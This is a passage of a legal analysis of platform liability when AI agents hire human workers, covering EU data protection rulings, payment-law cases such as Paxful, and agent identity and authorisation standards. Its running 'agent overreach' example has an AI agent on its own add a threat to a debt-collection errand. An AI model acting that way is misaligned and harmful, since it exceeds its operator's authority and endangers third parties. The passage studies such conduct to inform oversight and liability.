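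According to the CJEU's *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), a court in Cluj awarded €7,000 to a woman who had complained about an advertisement on Russmedia's marketplace. A second court reversed this because Russmedia was only a host and had acted quickly. The Court of Appeal then asked the CJEU to interpret EU law. The second court's answer looks right under Article 6 of the DSA, or the older directive that applied in 2018, because Russmedia didn't know about the advertisement until she complained, and then it took it down.

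The CJEU started instead from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or business that decides why and how to use the data. The advertiser was clearly a controller, and the court held that Russmedia was one too, so the two shared responsibility.

The Court gave two main reasons. First, Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy, modify and pass on their content. Second, it helped determine how the data reached the public, as a marketplace does by choosing how to present advertisements, how long to show them and under which headings. The first reason depends partly on Russmedia's terms, but the second would apply to almost any marketplace. Korpisaari (2026) cautiously writes in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* that a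 marketplace "may qualify" as a joint controller.

The woman's supposed sex work counted as sensitive data, a category that also includes health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. False statements count too. So does information that reveals such a fact only after somebody combines it with other information. The CJEU ruled that a marketplace must do the following before publication:

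1. Identify advertisements that contain sensitive data.
2. Collect and verify the advertiser's identity, and check whether the data are about the advertiser.
3. If they are about somebody else, refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser proves that this person explicitly consented or that another legal exception applies.

The marketplace must also take technical measures against copying. The court didn't demand perfect security, and a marketplace whose advertisement is copied may still prove that its measures were appropriate. RentAHuman might struggle to prove this, because researchers downloaded every public listing in a single day.

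These duties apply if the marketplace "knows or ought to know" that users are generally likely to post sensitive data. The US Supreme Court required much more in Taamneh and Cox, where general knowledge of misuse was not enough for liability.

Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption because the directive containing it excluded questions covered by data protection law. The CJEU added that the GDPR's duties cannot count as general monitoring. A marketplace keeps the exemption for other claims, such as one over counterfeit goods. The newer DSA also leaves the GDPR intact, so the result should be the same under it. The CJEU left the Romanian court to decide whether the woman should get her €7,000.

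When an AI agent posts a listing that contains sensitive data, the platform must check the identity of the agent's operator, because the GDPR defines a controller as a person or an organisation. Linking the agent to a human operator's account gives the platform somebody to verify, but letting the agent register itself would not be enough.

### Whether marketplaces can comply

The judgment surprised many lawyers, partly because the court's own adviser had recommended the opposite. Advocate General Szpunar concluded in February 2025 that marketplace operators were exempt as neutral hosts (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) argues that no website with user content can now operate legally in the EU.

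That goes too far, since the required checks concern sensitive data and the GDPR allows cost and risk to be considered in deciding which measures are appropriate. But the court's answer on monitoring is weak. A marketplace has to examine every advertisement to find the ones that contain sensitive data, and the court dismisses this problem in one sentence. Its reasoning about identity may also extend beyond sensitive data, although the ruling itself does not. One of the court's arguments was that joint controllers must divide their duties between them, which is impossible if one is anonymous to the other. This would be equally true of an advertisement containing only somebody's name and address.

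A writer on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that the court relied on a probably harmless clause in Russmedia's terms and hinted, without evidence, that the company had helped to spread the advertisement. The court does refer to the clause several times, but when it discusses copying, it assumes that Russmedia had not passed the advertisement on.

A marketplace with only a few hundred listings could use an AI model to scan them for sensitive data at very little cost. Verifying identities would cost more and drive away some honest hirers, but only a minority of errands should need it. Misclassification is the bigger worry, because "collect my prescription" and "find out which clinic she visits" both concern health, though only the second seeks information about someone else.

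### Rulings in 2026 on algorithms and partnerships

The CJEU narrowed the exemption itself in two further cases. The French company Coyote System runs a driving app that relays users' warnings about roadside checks. According to the CJEU's press release on the June judgment, *Information society services* (2026), a service controls information if it uses an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order to rebroadcast it. Such a service isn't exempt, even if no employee has seen the information.

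In the second case, Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over videos promoting gambling. Before agreeing to share advertising revenue with the videos' creator, Google had reviewed the main theme of the creator's channel and its most viewed or newest videos. The CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026) explains that such a review gives a company specific knowledge of the content and that the company no longer acts as a mere intermediary.

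FitzGerald (2026), in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, argues that the Coyote System ruling leaves little of the hosting exemption, Europe's equivalent of Section 230. Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, warns that it will damage free expression. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, reads the ruling more narrowly and considers basic recommendation, categorisation and indexing still neutral. Matheson's reading is more convincing, because the court cited and did not overturn its earlier YouTube ruling, which allowed recommendations based on users' preferences.

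A German court took the idea further on 17 September 2026, when it held Meta liable for fake investment advertisements because of how Meta's advertising algorithms work, according to *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson would rather see governments pursue the fraudsters. That is reasonable when the fraudsters can be found, but governments may be unable to find an anonymous operator with several agent identities.

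Sorting listings by date or city should be safe for a hiring marketplace, but using a model to choose which worker sees which task, and in what order, is riskier. If RentAHuman's staff study an enterprise customer's typical tasks before granting it better payment terms, the platform may lose the exemption for that customer's listings, much as Google did. Article 7 protects a search for illegal content, but probably not a review for commercial reasons. The platform could also lose the exemption for a poster's listings if employees read them before selling the poster a "certified" badge.

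### Fines for marketplaces

The European Commission has fined two marketplaces under the DSA, both in 2026. In May it fined Temu €200 million, following a preliminary finding against the company in July 2025. On 20 July it fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA penalty so far (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*). The only other fine under the act was €120 million for the social network X in December 2025 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

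The Commission punished AliExpress for assessing the risks badly and doing too little to reduce them, so the company could not defend itself by showing that it hadn't known about a particular toy or handbag. The Commission did not treat either AliExpress or Temu as the seller of each illegal product. Temu's remedies follow the same approach. The plan described in The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) requires Temu to analyse its own platform's risks, measure whether its countermeasures work, and examine whether its recommendations help illegal goods spread. Temu has four months from late October to produce an interim assessment.

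These duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and AliExpress had 193 million. RentAHuman has 787,000 profiles worldwide, less than 2% of the threshold, so fines like these are a poor guide to its risk. A national regulator could still act against it for lacking a reporting system or ignoring Article 18.

### Britain, and the rights of workers

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 is in some ways better suited to AI agents. It covers services on which users can encounter content posted by other users, including marketplace listings, and has no general exemption for small firms. Since March 2025 these services have had to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it quickly once they know of it. Fraud, harassment and stalking are among the priority offences. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up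 to the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Under the act, a bot can also count as a user if the platform doesn't control it. To decide whether a bot's post is illegal, the platform considers the state of mind of the person who controls the bot or, if the platform doesn't know who that is, of the person who may be assumed to control it. A listing for someone to frighten a debtor could therefore count as illegal content even though the agent has no intentions and its real operator never wanted a threat.

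The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects individuals whose paid work is organised by platforms that use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes that the worker is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. A human must also decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive is designed for platforms whose algorithms direct the workers, but on RentAHuman a customer or a customer's agent usually does this, so many of its workers may fall outside the presumption. If a court did find that a worker was the platform's employee, people harmed by the worker could also have a claim against the platform, because many countries make employers pay for harm their employees do at work. The hosting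 exemption would not cover a claim about the employee's conduct.

### The three test examples in Europe

An email provider that found the account-farming listing could send RentAHuman a notice under Article 16. It would need to explain which law the listing broke, not just which of the provider's terms. Evidence that the same poster's earlier accounts had been used for fraud would greatly strengthen the notice. RentAHuman would then have to remove the listing quickly or lose the exemption. An agent might post the task again within seconds under another name. In a 2019 case about Facebook, the CJEU ruled that a national court can order a host to remove content identical or equivalent to a post already found unlawful, as long as the host doesn't have to make its own legal assessment each time. A filter could detect "100 email accounts, shared password" in a new listing without breaching the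 ban on general monitoring.

Russmedia could matter most in cases of split surveillance. Suppose one errand describes a man leaving his home, another describes the same man at a building that turns out to be a cancer clinic, and a third describes his car outside a house at night. No single listing need reveal anything about his health, but the CJEU counts facts that emerge from cross-referencing as sensitive data. His lawyer could argue that the platform should have detected the sensitive data, verified who was posting and demanded proof of consent. Verification might also show that one operator was behind several agent identities. But the judgment doesn't establish that a marketplace must compare listings, and the argument is weaker if the listings give only addresses and the rest is in the workers' private reports.

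The man would also have to show that the GDPR covers RentAHuman, a company in San Francisco. The GDPR applies to a foreign business that uses the data of people in the EU if it offers them services or monitors their behaviour. RentAHuman has not offered this man any services, so he would have to persuade a court that its processing of his data is related to the monitoring of his behaviour.

In agent overreach, Article 18 could apply as soon as a platform employee reads "scare him into paying". If the threat put the debtor's safety at risk, the platform would have to report its suspicion, even if an administrator learned of the threat only from the worker's proof of completion.

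If the listing publicly gave the debtor's name and address, he could also claim compensation under the GDPR. Debts aren't sensitive data, so the specific checks in Russmedia would not apply, but a controller still needs a legal basis for publishing ordinary personal data. If the publication was unlawful and led to the visit, the platform would have to prove that it was not in any way responsible. It could reduce this risk by showing the address only to the worker who gets the job. That would help even if the agent had disguised the threat as a delivery, because nobody else would see the address.

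## Paxful: the duties of businesses that hold and move payments

American law is much stricter with businesses that move money than with websites that publish listings. A money transmitter must identify customers, keep records and report suspicious payments without waiting for a complaint, and Section 230 does not exempt it from these duties. Paxful, an online marketplace where people traded bitcoin, neglected them for years and pleaded guilty to three federal conspiracies.

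### What a money transmitter must do

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks and other financial businesses to help the government detect money laundering. It covers money transmitters, which accept money or a substitute such as bitcoin from one person and pass it to another. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces the act. Most of the duties in the table come from eCFR's *Rules for Money Services Businesses*, the government's online text of the regulations as of June 2026. The rule on larger transfers is separate. It still appeared in December 2025 on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations.

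| Duty | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Register with FinCEN | To every money transmitter | 180 days after the business opens |
| Adopt a written programme against money laundering | To every money transmitter | 90 days after the business opens |
| Record the details of a transfer | At $3,000 or more | At the time of the transfer |
| Report suspicious activity | At $2,000 or more | 30 days after detecting it |
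| Report cash | Above $10,000 in one business day | 15 days after the payment |

The business must keep these records and copies of its reports for five years. Its programme must suit its size and risks, and include staff training, a person in charge of compliance and an independent review. An employee who doesn't run the programme can do the review, so even a company of three could meet that requirement.

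A transmitter must report a payment of at least $2,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that somebody is using the business to commit a crime. Connected payments that add up to $2,000 also count. Having reason to suspect is close to constructive knowledge, so leaving complaints unread is no defence.

A business that reports a payment must not tell the customer about the report. If a marketplace used an AI model to answer agents' questions about delayed payments, it would have to make sure the model's answers never revealed a report. Reporting a payment doesn't necessarily stop it, and a business that knowingly keeps moving criminal money can commit a more serious offence.

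That offence is in section 1960 of title 18 of the US Code, which punishes running an unlicensed money transmitting business with up to five years in prison. It covers businesses that lack a required state licence or have not registered with FinCEN. Despite the offence's name, a business with every licence it needs can still be guilty if it transmits money it knows to be the proceeds of crime, or money intended to support unlawful activity.

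### Paxful's missing checks

Mohamed Azab Youssef and Artur Schaback founded Paxful in July 2015. Customers traded bitcoin with one another for cash, prepaid cards and gift cards, while Paxful held the bitcoin in an escrow wallet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) notes that a trust company looked after the wallet from 2016, but Paxful kept the private key, the code needed to release the bitcoin. Paxful therefore still controlled its customers' money.

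From January 2017 to early September 2019, Paxful handled 26.7 million trades worth nearly $3 billion, an average of about $112 each. At that average, no more than about 6% of the trades could have been worth $2,000 or more. A business like this could hardly detect crime by checking only large payments.

Paxful advertised "buying without ID". Undercover officers opened accounts with just an account name and an email address. An AI agent needs about the same to register itself on RentAHuman. One officer named an account "Therealpureheroin", told a buyer on Paxful's chat system about selling heroin online, and then sold the buyer bitcoin through the account.

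Paxful also lied to the businesses that were supposed to check it. In August 2016 Youssef sent a financial institution an anti-money-laundering policy that was largely copied from a university's and that Paxful never applied. At other times Paxful claimed that the traders on its site were responsible for checking identities. It had no compliance officer until about November 2018 and filed its first report of suspicious activity in November 2019. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that Paxful's leaders had told employees not to file such reports.

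The company made these admissions in a plea bargain, so no jury tested them and they don't prove a case against Youssef personally. But they include dated emails and messages, which are better evidence than a general confession.

### The "Backpage Effect"

Paxful approached Backpage in July 2015, when the classified ads site could no longer take card payments. It built a "Pay With Paxful" button for the site and wrote a guide to buying bitcoin to pay for ads there. Youssef boasted of the "Backpage Effect" on Paxful's growth. In an email, he described three months of answering calls from desperate escorts and "angry pimps", so he could hardly deny knowing what the customers were paying for.

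According to the U.S. Department of Justice, nearly $15 million in bitcoin moved from Paxful to Backpage between December 2015 and September 2016. FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Fines Money Services Business for AML and Sanctions Violations* puts transactions related to a site known for facilitating prostitution at over $24 million, none of them reported. The larger figure may cover a longer period or more kinds of payment.

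After the government seized Backpage in 2018, Paxful began working with a similar site. Its employees discussed the need to "tread lightly" because of Backpage's legal trouble. In June 2018, one of them helped an undercover agent with a disputed trade after the agent explained that the trade was connected with advertisements and that "girls" owed him 90% of their profits. This is far worse than failing to notice a bad customer, because Paxful sought the business and kept helping after learning what it was.

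Paxful admitted conspiring to neglect its anti-money-laundering programme, to transmit criminal funds in violation of section 1960, and to promote prostitution in violation of the Travel Act. The Travel Act charge resembles the main charge against Backpage's owners, although Paxful published no advertisements for the sites it served.

### Penalties the company could not pay

Paxful agreed that $112.5 million was the right criminal penalty. That figure included a 25% reduction for cooperation, according to the IRS's *Virtual asset trading platform pleads guilty to violating the travel act* (2025). But the government concluded that Paxful could pay no more than $4 million, and the court imposed that sum in February 2026, according to the IRS's *Virtual asset trading platform sentenced for violating the travel act* (2026).

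FinCEN also imposed a civil penalty of $3.5 million, but credited Paxful with $1.75 million of its payment to the Department of Justice. The two penalties therefore cost Paxful about $5.75 million in total, less than a fifth of the $29.7 million in revenue it collected between 2017 and September 2019. Fines are a weak deterrent if a company can spend what it earned and later claim that it cannot pay.

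Prosecuting individuals may deter more. Schaback pleaded guilty in July 2024 to conspiring to neglect the programme. He faced a maximum sentence of five years and also had to leave the company's board, according to the IRS's *Paxful Inc. co-founder pleads guilty to conspiracy*.

### Tornado Cash, where nobody held the money

Paxful's private key made it easy to show that the company transmitted money. The case of Roman Storm, who helped create Tornado Cash, is harder. Tornado Cash is software that pools cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't easily match a withdrawal with a deposit. Each user keeps a secret code for withdrawing their own money. From 2020 the developers could neither change the core programs nor take the money in them, so Storm argued that he had transmitted nothing.

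Prosecutors replied that Storm and his colleagues ran the website through which most people used the pools, and that they knew North Korean hackers were among the users. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the section 1960 charge, holding that a business can transmit money without controlling it. On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, as Money Laundering News reported. Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the other two charges.

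Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official announced that prosecutors would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers don't control users' assets. This policy would help a future defendant, but it doesn't bind judges and a later administration could drop it.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the dispute was about the location of the trial and the forensic evidence, so the appeal did not settle the question of control.

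A hiring marketplace could build its escrow like Tornado Cash, with a program that pays the worker when the agent approves the job. That might help it avoid the rules for money transmitters, but its case for avoiding them would be weak if its staff could still decide who gets the money in a dispute, as administrators can on RentAHuman.

### Payments that belong together

A person can try to avoid a report by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Aggregation* addresses this by treating several cash payments as one if the financial business knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in a business day. That wording would cover one operator who acts through several AI agents.

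In 2003, FinCEN considered a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two shops on the same day and asked both to send the money to the same person. Both shops worked for one licensed transmitter. Neither shop knew about the other payment, but the transmitter knew about both. Civic Research Institute's *Money Laundering, Terrorism & Financial Institutions* explains that the transmitter had to report the $14,000 because the duty depended on what the transmitter itself knew.

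The workers in split surveillance are much like the shops, since each knows only one errand while the platform holds all the listings. But the 2003 ruling concerned a transmitter that already knew the payments belonged together, whereas a platform may have the three errands in its database under different names without any employee having connected them.

The rule for ordinary businesses that receive large sums in cash goes further. These businesses must add up payments for "related transactions" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), which include transactions that the business has reason to know are connected. This rule would be a better model for marketplaces, because a marketplace couldn't escape the duty by declining to compare its own records.

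Dividing payments can also be a crime, even when the money comes from a legal source. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324), anyone who divides a transaction "for the purpose of evading" certain reports or records faces up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years if the person does so while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Since 1994, prosecutors haven't had to prove that the person knew dividing payments was a crime.

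This has caught people who were hiding nothing. Carole Hinders ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and kept her bank deposits below $10,000 because her mother had told her it would save the bank paperwork. In 2013 the government seized nearly $33,000 from her account, and it dropped the case only after her story became public. Congress later restricted such seizures.

An offence of dividing tasks would need the same element of purpose, because people divide work for many good reasons. It could apply to a stalker who tells an agent to make the errands look unrelated, but it would not apply to an operator whose agent divided a task without being told to.

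### Ten errands at $10

Suppose an operator wants to know one man's daily movements and hires workers for ten errands in a week at $10 each. At that price, it would take 200 errands to reach the $2,000 threshold for reporting suspicious activity, so a rule for tasks would have to count something other than money.

Assume the operator uses five agent identities to post two errands each. Six errands are charged to one card, and the other four to four different cards. Four errands take place outside the man's home, three at his office and three at his gym. Five listings describe him or his car. The platform's software sends a group of errands to an employee if at least four from the same week match.

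For comparison, 40 unconnected shops each pay a worker $35 that week to collect a parcel from the same depot.

| What the software groups by | Surveillance errands | Parcel collections |
|---|---|---|
| Money, with an alert at $2,000 | $100, no alert | $1,400, no alert |
| Account | 2 match, no alert | 1 per account, no alert |
| Payment card | 6 match, alert | 1 per card, no alert |
| Place | 4 match, alert | 40 match, false alert |
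| Person described | 5 match, alert | None, no alert |

Grouping by card works best here, with six matches and no false alerts, but it fails if the operator uses a different card for each identity. Grouping by person finds five of the errands, but an agent could avoid this by giving only an address and a time, without a description. Grouping by place is harder to avoid, because the errands depend on where the man is, but it produces false alerts at every busy building. An employee could dismiss the depot after a quick check, and the software could then ignore parcel collections there.

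Financial regulators already vary some reporting thresholds by location. FinCEN has ordered certain money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash payments of $1,000 or more, a tenth of the usual threshold. A marketplace could likewise set a lower threshold for errands outside private homes than for errands at shops.

Grouping by person has a serious drawback, because the platform would compile the same file on the man's movements that the operator wanted. It would need to limit who could see the file and delete it once an employee had cleared the errands.

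### Who has these duties on a hiring marketplace

RentAHuman's escrow and its cut of each payment probably don't make it a money transmitter under federal law. The Treasury's definition excludes businesses that accept and pass on money only as an integral part of selling another service. In 2014 the Treasury applied this exception to a company that held buyers' money until online sellers had delivered their goods or services. A marketplace that holds $35 until somebody has collected a parcel does much the same thing.

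The argument weakens as payment becomes a separate service. If users could keep a balance in platform credits, send credits to one another and withdraw them as cryptocurrency, they could move money without hiring anyone. Paying workers in bitcoin is also riskier than paying them in dollars. Later in 2014, the bureau ruled that a company that took ordinary money from customers and paid merchants in bitcoin was a money transmitter.

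State law may still require a licence where federal law does not. Many states exempt a business that collects money as the seller's agent. Under that arrangement, a hirer who has paid the platform has legally paid the worker. California also licenses internet escrow companies, and the freelance marketplace Upwork set up such a company to hold its clients' payments.

The simpler solution is for a licensed processor such as Stripe to hold the money. The processor then has its own duties under payment law, and the platform avoids most of those duties because it never controls the funds. But if the platform is a money transmitter, it can't transfer its duties by contract. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow two businesses involved in the same payment to file a single report of a problem, but each remains responsible for detecting it.

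Payment processors mainly verify the people who receive money through a platform, which on RentAHuman means the workers. The hirer pays by card, and the platform may learn little more than the name on the card. The platform would have to run its own check to find out who was hiring.

### Cost and exclusion

Identity checks are expensive relative to a $10 errand. Assuming a check costs $1.50 and the platform keeps $2 from each errand, checking a hirer who posts only once uses up three quarters of the platform's fee, while checking one who posts 20 errands uses less than 4% of the fees. At that price, checking all 787,000 people with profiles on RentAHuman would cost nearly $1.2 million, and most of that would be wasted because few of them ever get a job.

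The harm from excluding people is harder to measure in money. RentAHuman refused bounties to JURIST's commentator, who had registered from Iran, without citing a specific law. The commentator argues that compliance software blocks far more than sanctions require, and gives the example of an Iranian student who can't buy a chess website membership that no regulation forbids.

American sanctions generally prohibit a US company from buying services from somebody who lives in Iran, so RentAHuman probably had little choice, and its refusal is not the best example of this. The broader complaint is still sound. FinCEN listed transactions with Iran among Paxful's failings and encourages businesses to use customers' internet addresses to avoid high-risk countries. A platform risks a penalty if it accepts somebody it should have refused, but loses almost nothing by turning away a legitimate user, so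 it will tend to refuse too many people.

A filter based on residence would accept an Iranian living in Toronto, but one based on nationality would not. Neither would do much to keep out dangerous hirers, because their agents can register without proof of identity.

### The three test examples under payment rules

At the $15 per account that one RentAHuman poster offered, the account-farming listing would cost $1,500, which is below the $2,000 threshold for a mandatory report. A second order from the same hirer would bring the total to $3,000. A transmitter that had read the listings would then have good reason to suspect fraud and would have to report it within 30 days. But the processor sees only small payments to many people, and the platform, which has the listings, probably has no duty to report. The processor could require the platform to pass on any listings that the platform's filter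 flags. It could then report the first order too, because the regulations allow voluntary reports below $2,000 and protect the business from being sued over them.

A money transmitter that handled the payments for surveillance split into separate errands would probably have nothing to report unless it had other information, such as from a police request. As part of its plea, Paxful promised to identify the subjects of police requests and monitor their transactions where appropriate. If police asked a hiring marketplace about one suspicious account, the marketplace could search for the same payment card under other agent identities and might find the remaining errands.

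In agent overreach, a payment can be reportable even if the operator is innocent, because a transmitter reports suspicious transactions without first having to identify a guilty person. If the agent pays $200 for each visit to a debtor, ten visits reach the $2,000 threshold. The operator's innocence matters more under section 1960, since the operator never intended the money to support a crime. A platform would be at real risk only if it was a transmitter and its staff kept releasing payments after learning about the threats.

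If the agent disguises the threat as a delivery, a price of $200 could be a clue, because that is a lot for handing over an envelope. But an agent that had looked up the usual rate would offer about $35, and a worker who thought the job was an ordinary delivery would have no reason to ask for more.

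## Checking who is hiring and keeping records

A payment business can find out whose card paid for a threatening visit, but the cardholder may never have asked for the visit. Establishing who is responsible also requires knowing which agent posted the task, whom it was acting for and what it had permission to do. The law does not yet require hiring marketplaces to find this out, except in a few special cases such as European advertisements that contain sensitive data.

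### What a platform would have to verify

A vetting duty would start with the operator. If the operator is a person, the platform would check an identity document or accept a bank's earlier identity check. If it is a company, the platform would look it up in a company register and identify someone with authority to act for it, since the name of a shell company with an unknown owner identifies the operator little better than an email address does.

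The platform then needs evidence that the agent acts for this operator. RentAHuman's pairing code could provide it if the platform had verified the paired account. The platform also needs proof of permission to hire, with limits on the price and type of task, because the operator may have connected the agent only to buy software. Narrow limits would reduce the damage if somebody stole the agent's key.

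Applying the strictest checks to everyone would drive away people who only want a parcel collected. A platform could vary them by task instead.

| Task | Check on the operator | Permission the agent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Online work that involves nobody else, such as designing a logo | A working payment method | A spending limit |
| An errand in a public place, such as collecting a parcel | A verified person or company | Permission to hire for errands, with a price limit |
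| A task that concerns another person or a private home, or opens accounts in bulk | A fresh identity check | The operator's approval of the exact listing |

Price is a poor way to sort tasks, because having someone watched can cost $10 an errand. The platform has to read each listing and will sometimes put one in the wrong row. A threat disguised as a parcel delivery might end up in the second row, but the platform would at least know who the operator was.

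Requiring the operator to approve listings, as in the third row, would prevent most agent overreach, because an operator who sees "scare him into paying" can reject the listing. It would also make agents much less convenient to use, and an operator who has to approve dozens of listings a day will probably stop reading them.

### Agent IDs, A-corps and signed permissions

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system (roughly, each chat session). The ID would contain a unique identifier and attributes such as the system's past incidents or the company that runs it. The paper lists crowdwork platforms among the services that might require IDs, because contact with people greatly increases what an AI system can do.

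These IDs identify software, and Chan and colleagues would attach the user's identity only in high-stakes settings. For a marketplace, the most useful feature is the link between an agent and any agents it creates. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user, using a warrant if they need the AI companies' logs. A user can break these links by copying instructions into a new session by hand, or avoid IDs by running an agent without going through an AI company. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, and would still let agents without them use services, perhaps with a cap on their requests.

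*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) goes much further, proposing a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would sign its actions with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature against a public key in a national registry. The agent in charge could issue more limited keys to other agents, such as one that can authorise purchases of up to $100.

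Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary registration to fail, partly because some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. They would eventually require agents to register and platforms to check the registration. A platform that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused. A milder version of the rule would apply only in high-risk fields.

An A-corp would make it much easier for a victim to establish liability when an agent oversteps. Anything done with the A-corp's key counts as its own act, so it cannot argue that an agent exceeded its authority, and the debtor would not have to prove what the operator had asked for. He might not recover much, though, because the owners would normally lose only what they had put into the A-corp. An operator could give one $500 and send it out to collect debts. Courts can hold owners personally liable for a company with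 far too little money, but the debtor would have to persuade a court to do so. The proposal also requires public recording of changes in ownership, yet it protects owners' privacy by letting them withhold their names from the other party to a deal unless legal process requires disclosure.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a working standard, though it is meant for shopping. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves a set of limits on a screen that no AI model controls. The signed limits form an "open mandate", which names the agent's key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that exact purchase. The seller and the businesses handling the payment then check that the purchase fits the limits. If the workshop that wanted its parcel had signed a limit of $40, an offer of $60 would fail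 this check.

Ordinary program code, not an AI model, must carry out these checks. Code can compare $35 with $40, but it cannot determine whether a task is lawful. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit, so a marketplace could add one for "deliveries only", but somebody would still have to categorize each listing correctly. The specification does not cover how one agent passes its permission to another, how long anyone must keep the mandates, or how to retrieve them in a dispute.

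Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly lets a shop check that an agent is genuine. The agent signs its request to the shop, and the shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The request also indicates whether the agent is there to browse or buy, and whether its user already has an account with the shop. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* adds that nobody can reuse an old request. A hiring marketplace could use the protocol to check that an agent is on an approved list, but not that its operator had agreed to a particular hire.

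| Proposal | What it identifies | Does it identify the operator? | Does it limit what the agent may do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs | One session of an AI system | Only if someone adds this | No |
| A-corp | A company run by agents | Yes, through the registry of owners | Yes, through keys with limits |
| AP2 | The user's permission for a purchase | It can verify the user's signature, which need not reveal a legal name | Yes, for what to buy and how to pay |
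| Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent | It can link the agent to a customer's account | It signals browsing or buying |

A marketplace would need to combine an identity check to establish who the operator is, an AP2-style mandate to show what the operator had allowed, and Chan and colleagues' links to connect the sub-agents.

On 28 April 2026, Google released the current version of the payment standard AP2, which covers purchases with no human present, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Google also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. By August, AP2 mandates were an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping by agents, and applied only if both sides supported them, according to UCP's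 *AP2 Mandates*.

Use is still low. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that agents were making few purchases. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October and expected to double that number within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). None of these standards appears to include a ready-made permission for hiring a person.

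### What to record about each task

A dispute may arise months after the platform checks the operator, so the platform also needs a record of each task. The table lists what that record should contain.

| Field | What to keep | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A reference number for the verified person or company, and who verified it | Whom can the victim sue? |
| Agent | Its ID, its key, any parent agent and the company that runs it | Did this operator's agent post the task? |
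| Authorisation | The signed limits and their dates | Could the agent hire for this task at this price? |
| Listing text and edits | Every version, with the time and author of each change | Who added the unlawful part? |
| Channel | Website, API or MCP | How did the listing reach the platform? |
| Worker | The verified account, the time of acceptance and the messages | What did the worker know? |
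| Proof | The worker's report, and who opened it and when | What happened, and who found out? |
| Payment | The payer, the amount, and who approved the release and when | Did anyone pay after learning of a crime? |

An example of agent overreach shows how the fields are used together. Suppose a builder tells an agent to get a customer to pay an overdue invoice, and the log contains these entries.

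| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The builder signs permission to spend up to $200 on recovering the debt |
| 9:04 | The agent posts "Visit a customer and ask for payment" for $150 through MCP |
| 9:30 | A worker accepts |
| 9:41 | The agent adds "make sure he is frightened" |
| 18:10 | The worker reports that the customer "won't forget again" |
| 18:11 | The agent approves the work and the platform releases $150 |
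| Tuesday, 8:15 | The builder opens the report |

The history of the listing shows that the worker accepted an ordinary visit. That history won't excuse the threat if he read the new line before setting off, but it would support a claim that he hadn't agreed to make threats when he took the job. If a platform stored only the final text, he would wrongly appear to have agreed to make the threat from the beginning.

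The same log shows that the agent wrote the line. If the platform's own drafting model had written it, the platform could have lost its immunity under American law. But the log also hurts the platform, because it shows that the text was on the platform's server for almost eight and a half hours before the worker reported back. The customer's lawyer would ask why no filter had caught it.

The payment entry helps the builder because the money was released before the builder opened the report the next morning, so the release was not a sign of approval. If the agent posts the same task about another customer on Wednesday, Tuesday's entry becomes the most important one in the log.

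The log still doesn't prove that the builder never wanted a threat, because the signed permission covers only the $200 and the purpose. It would look the same if the builder had typed "frighten him if you have to" into the chat.

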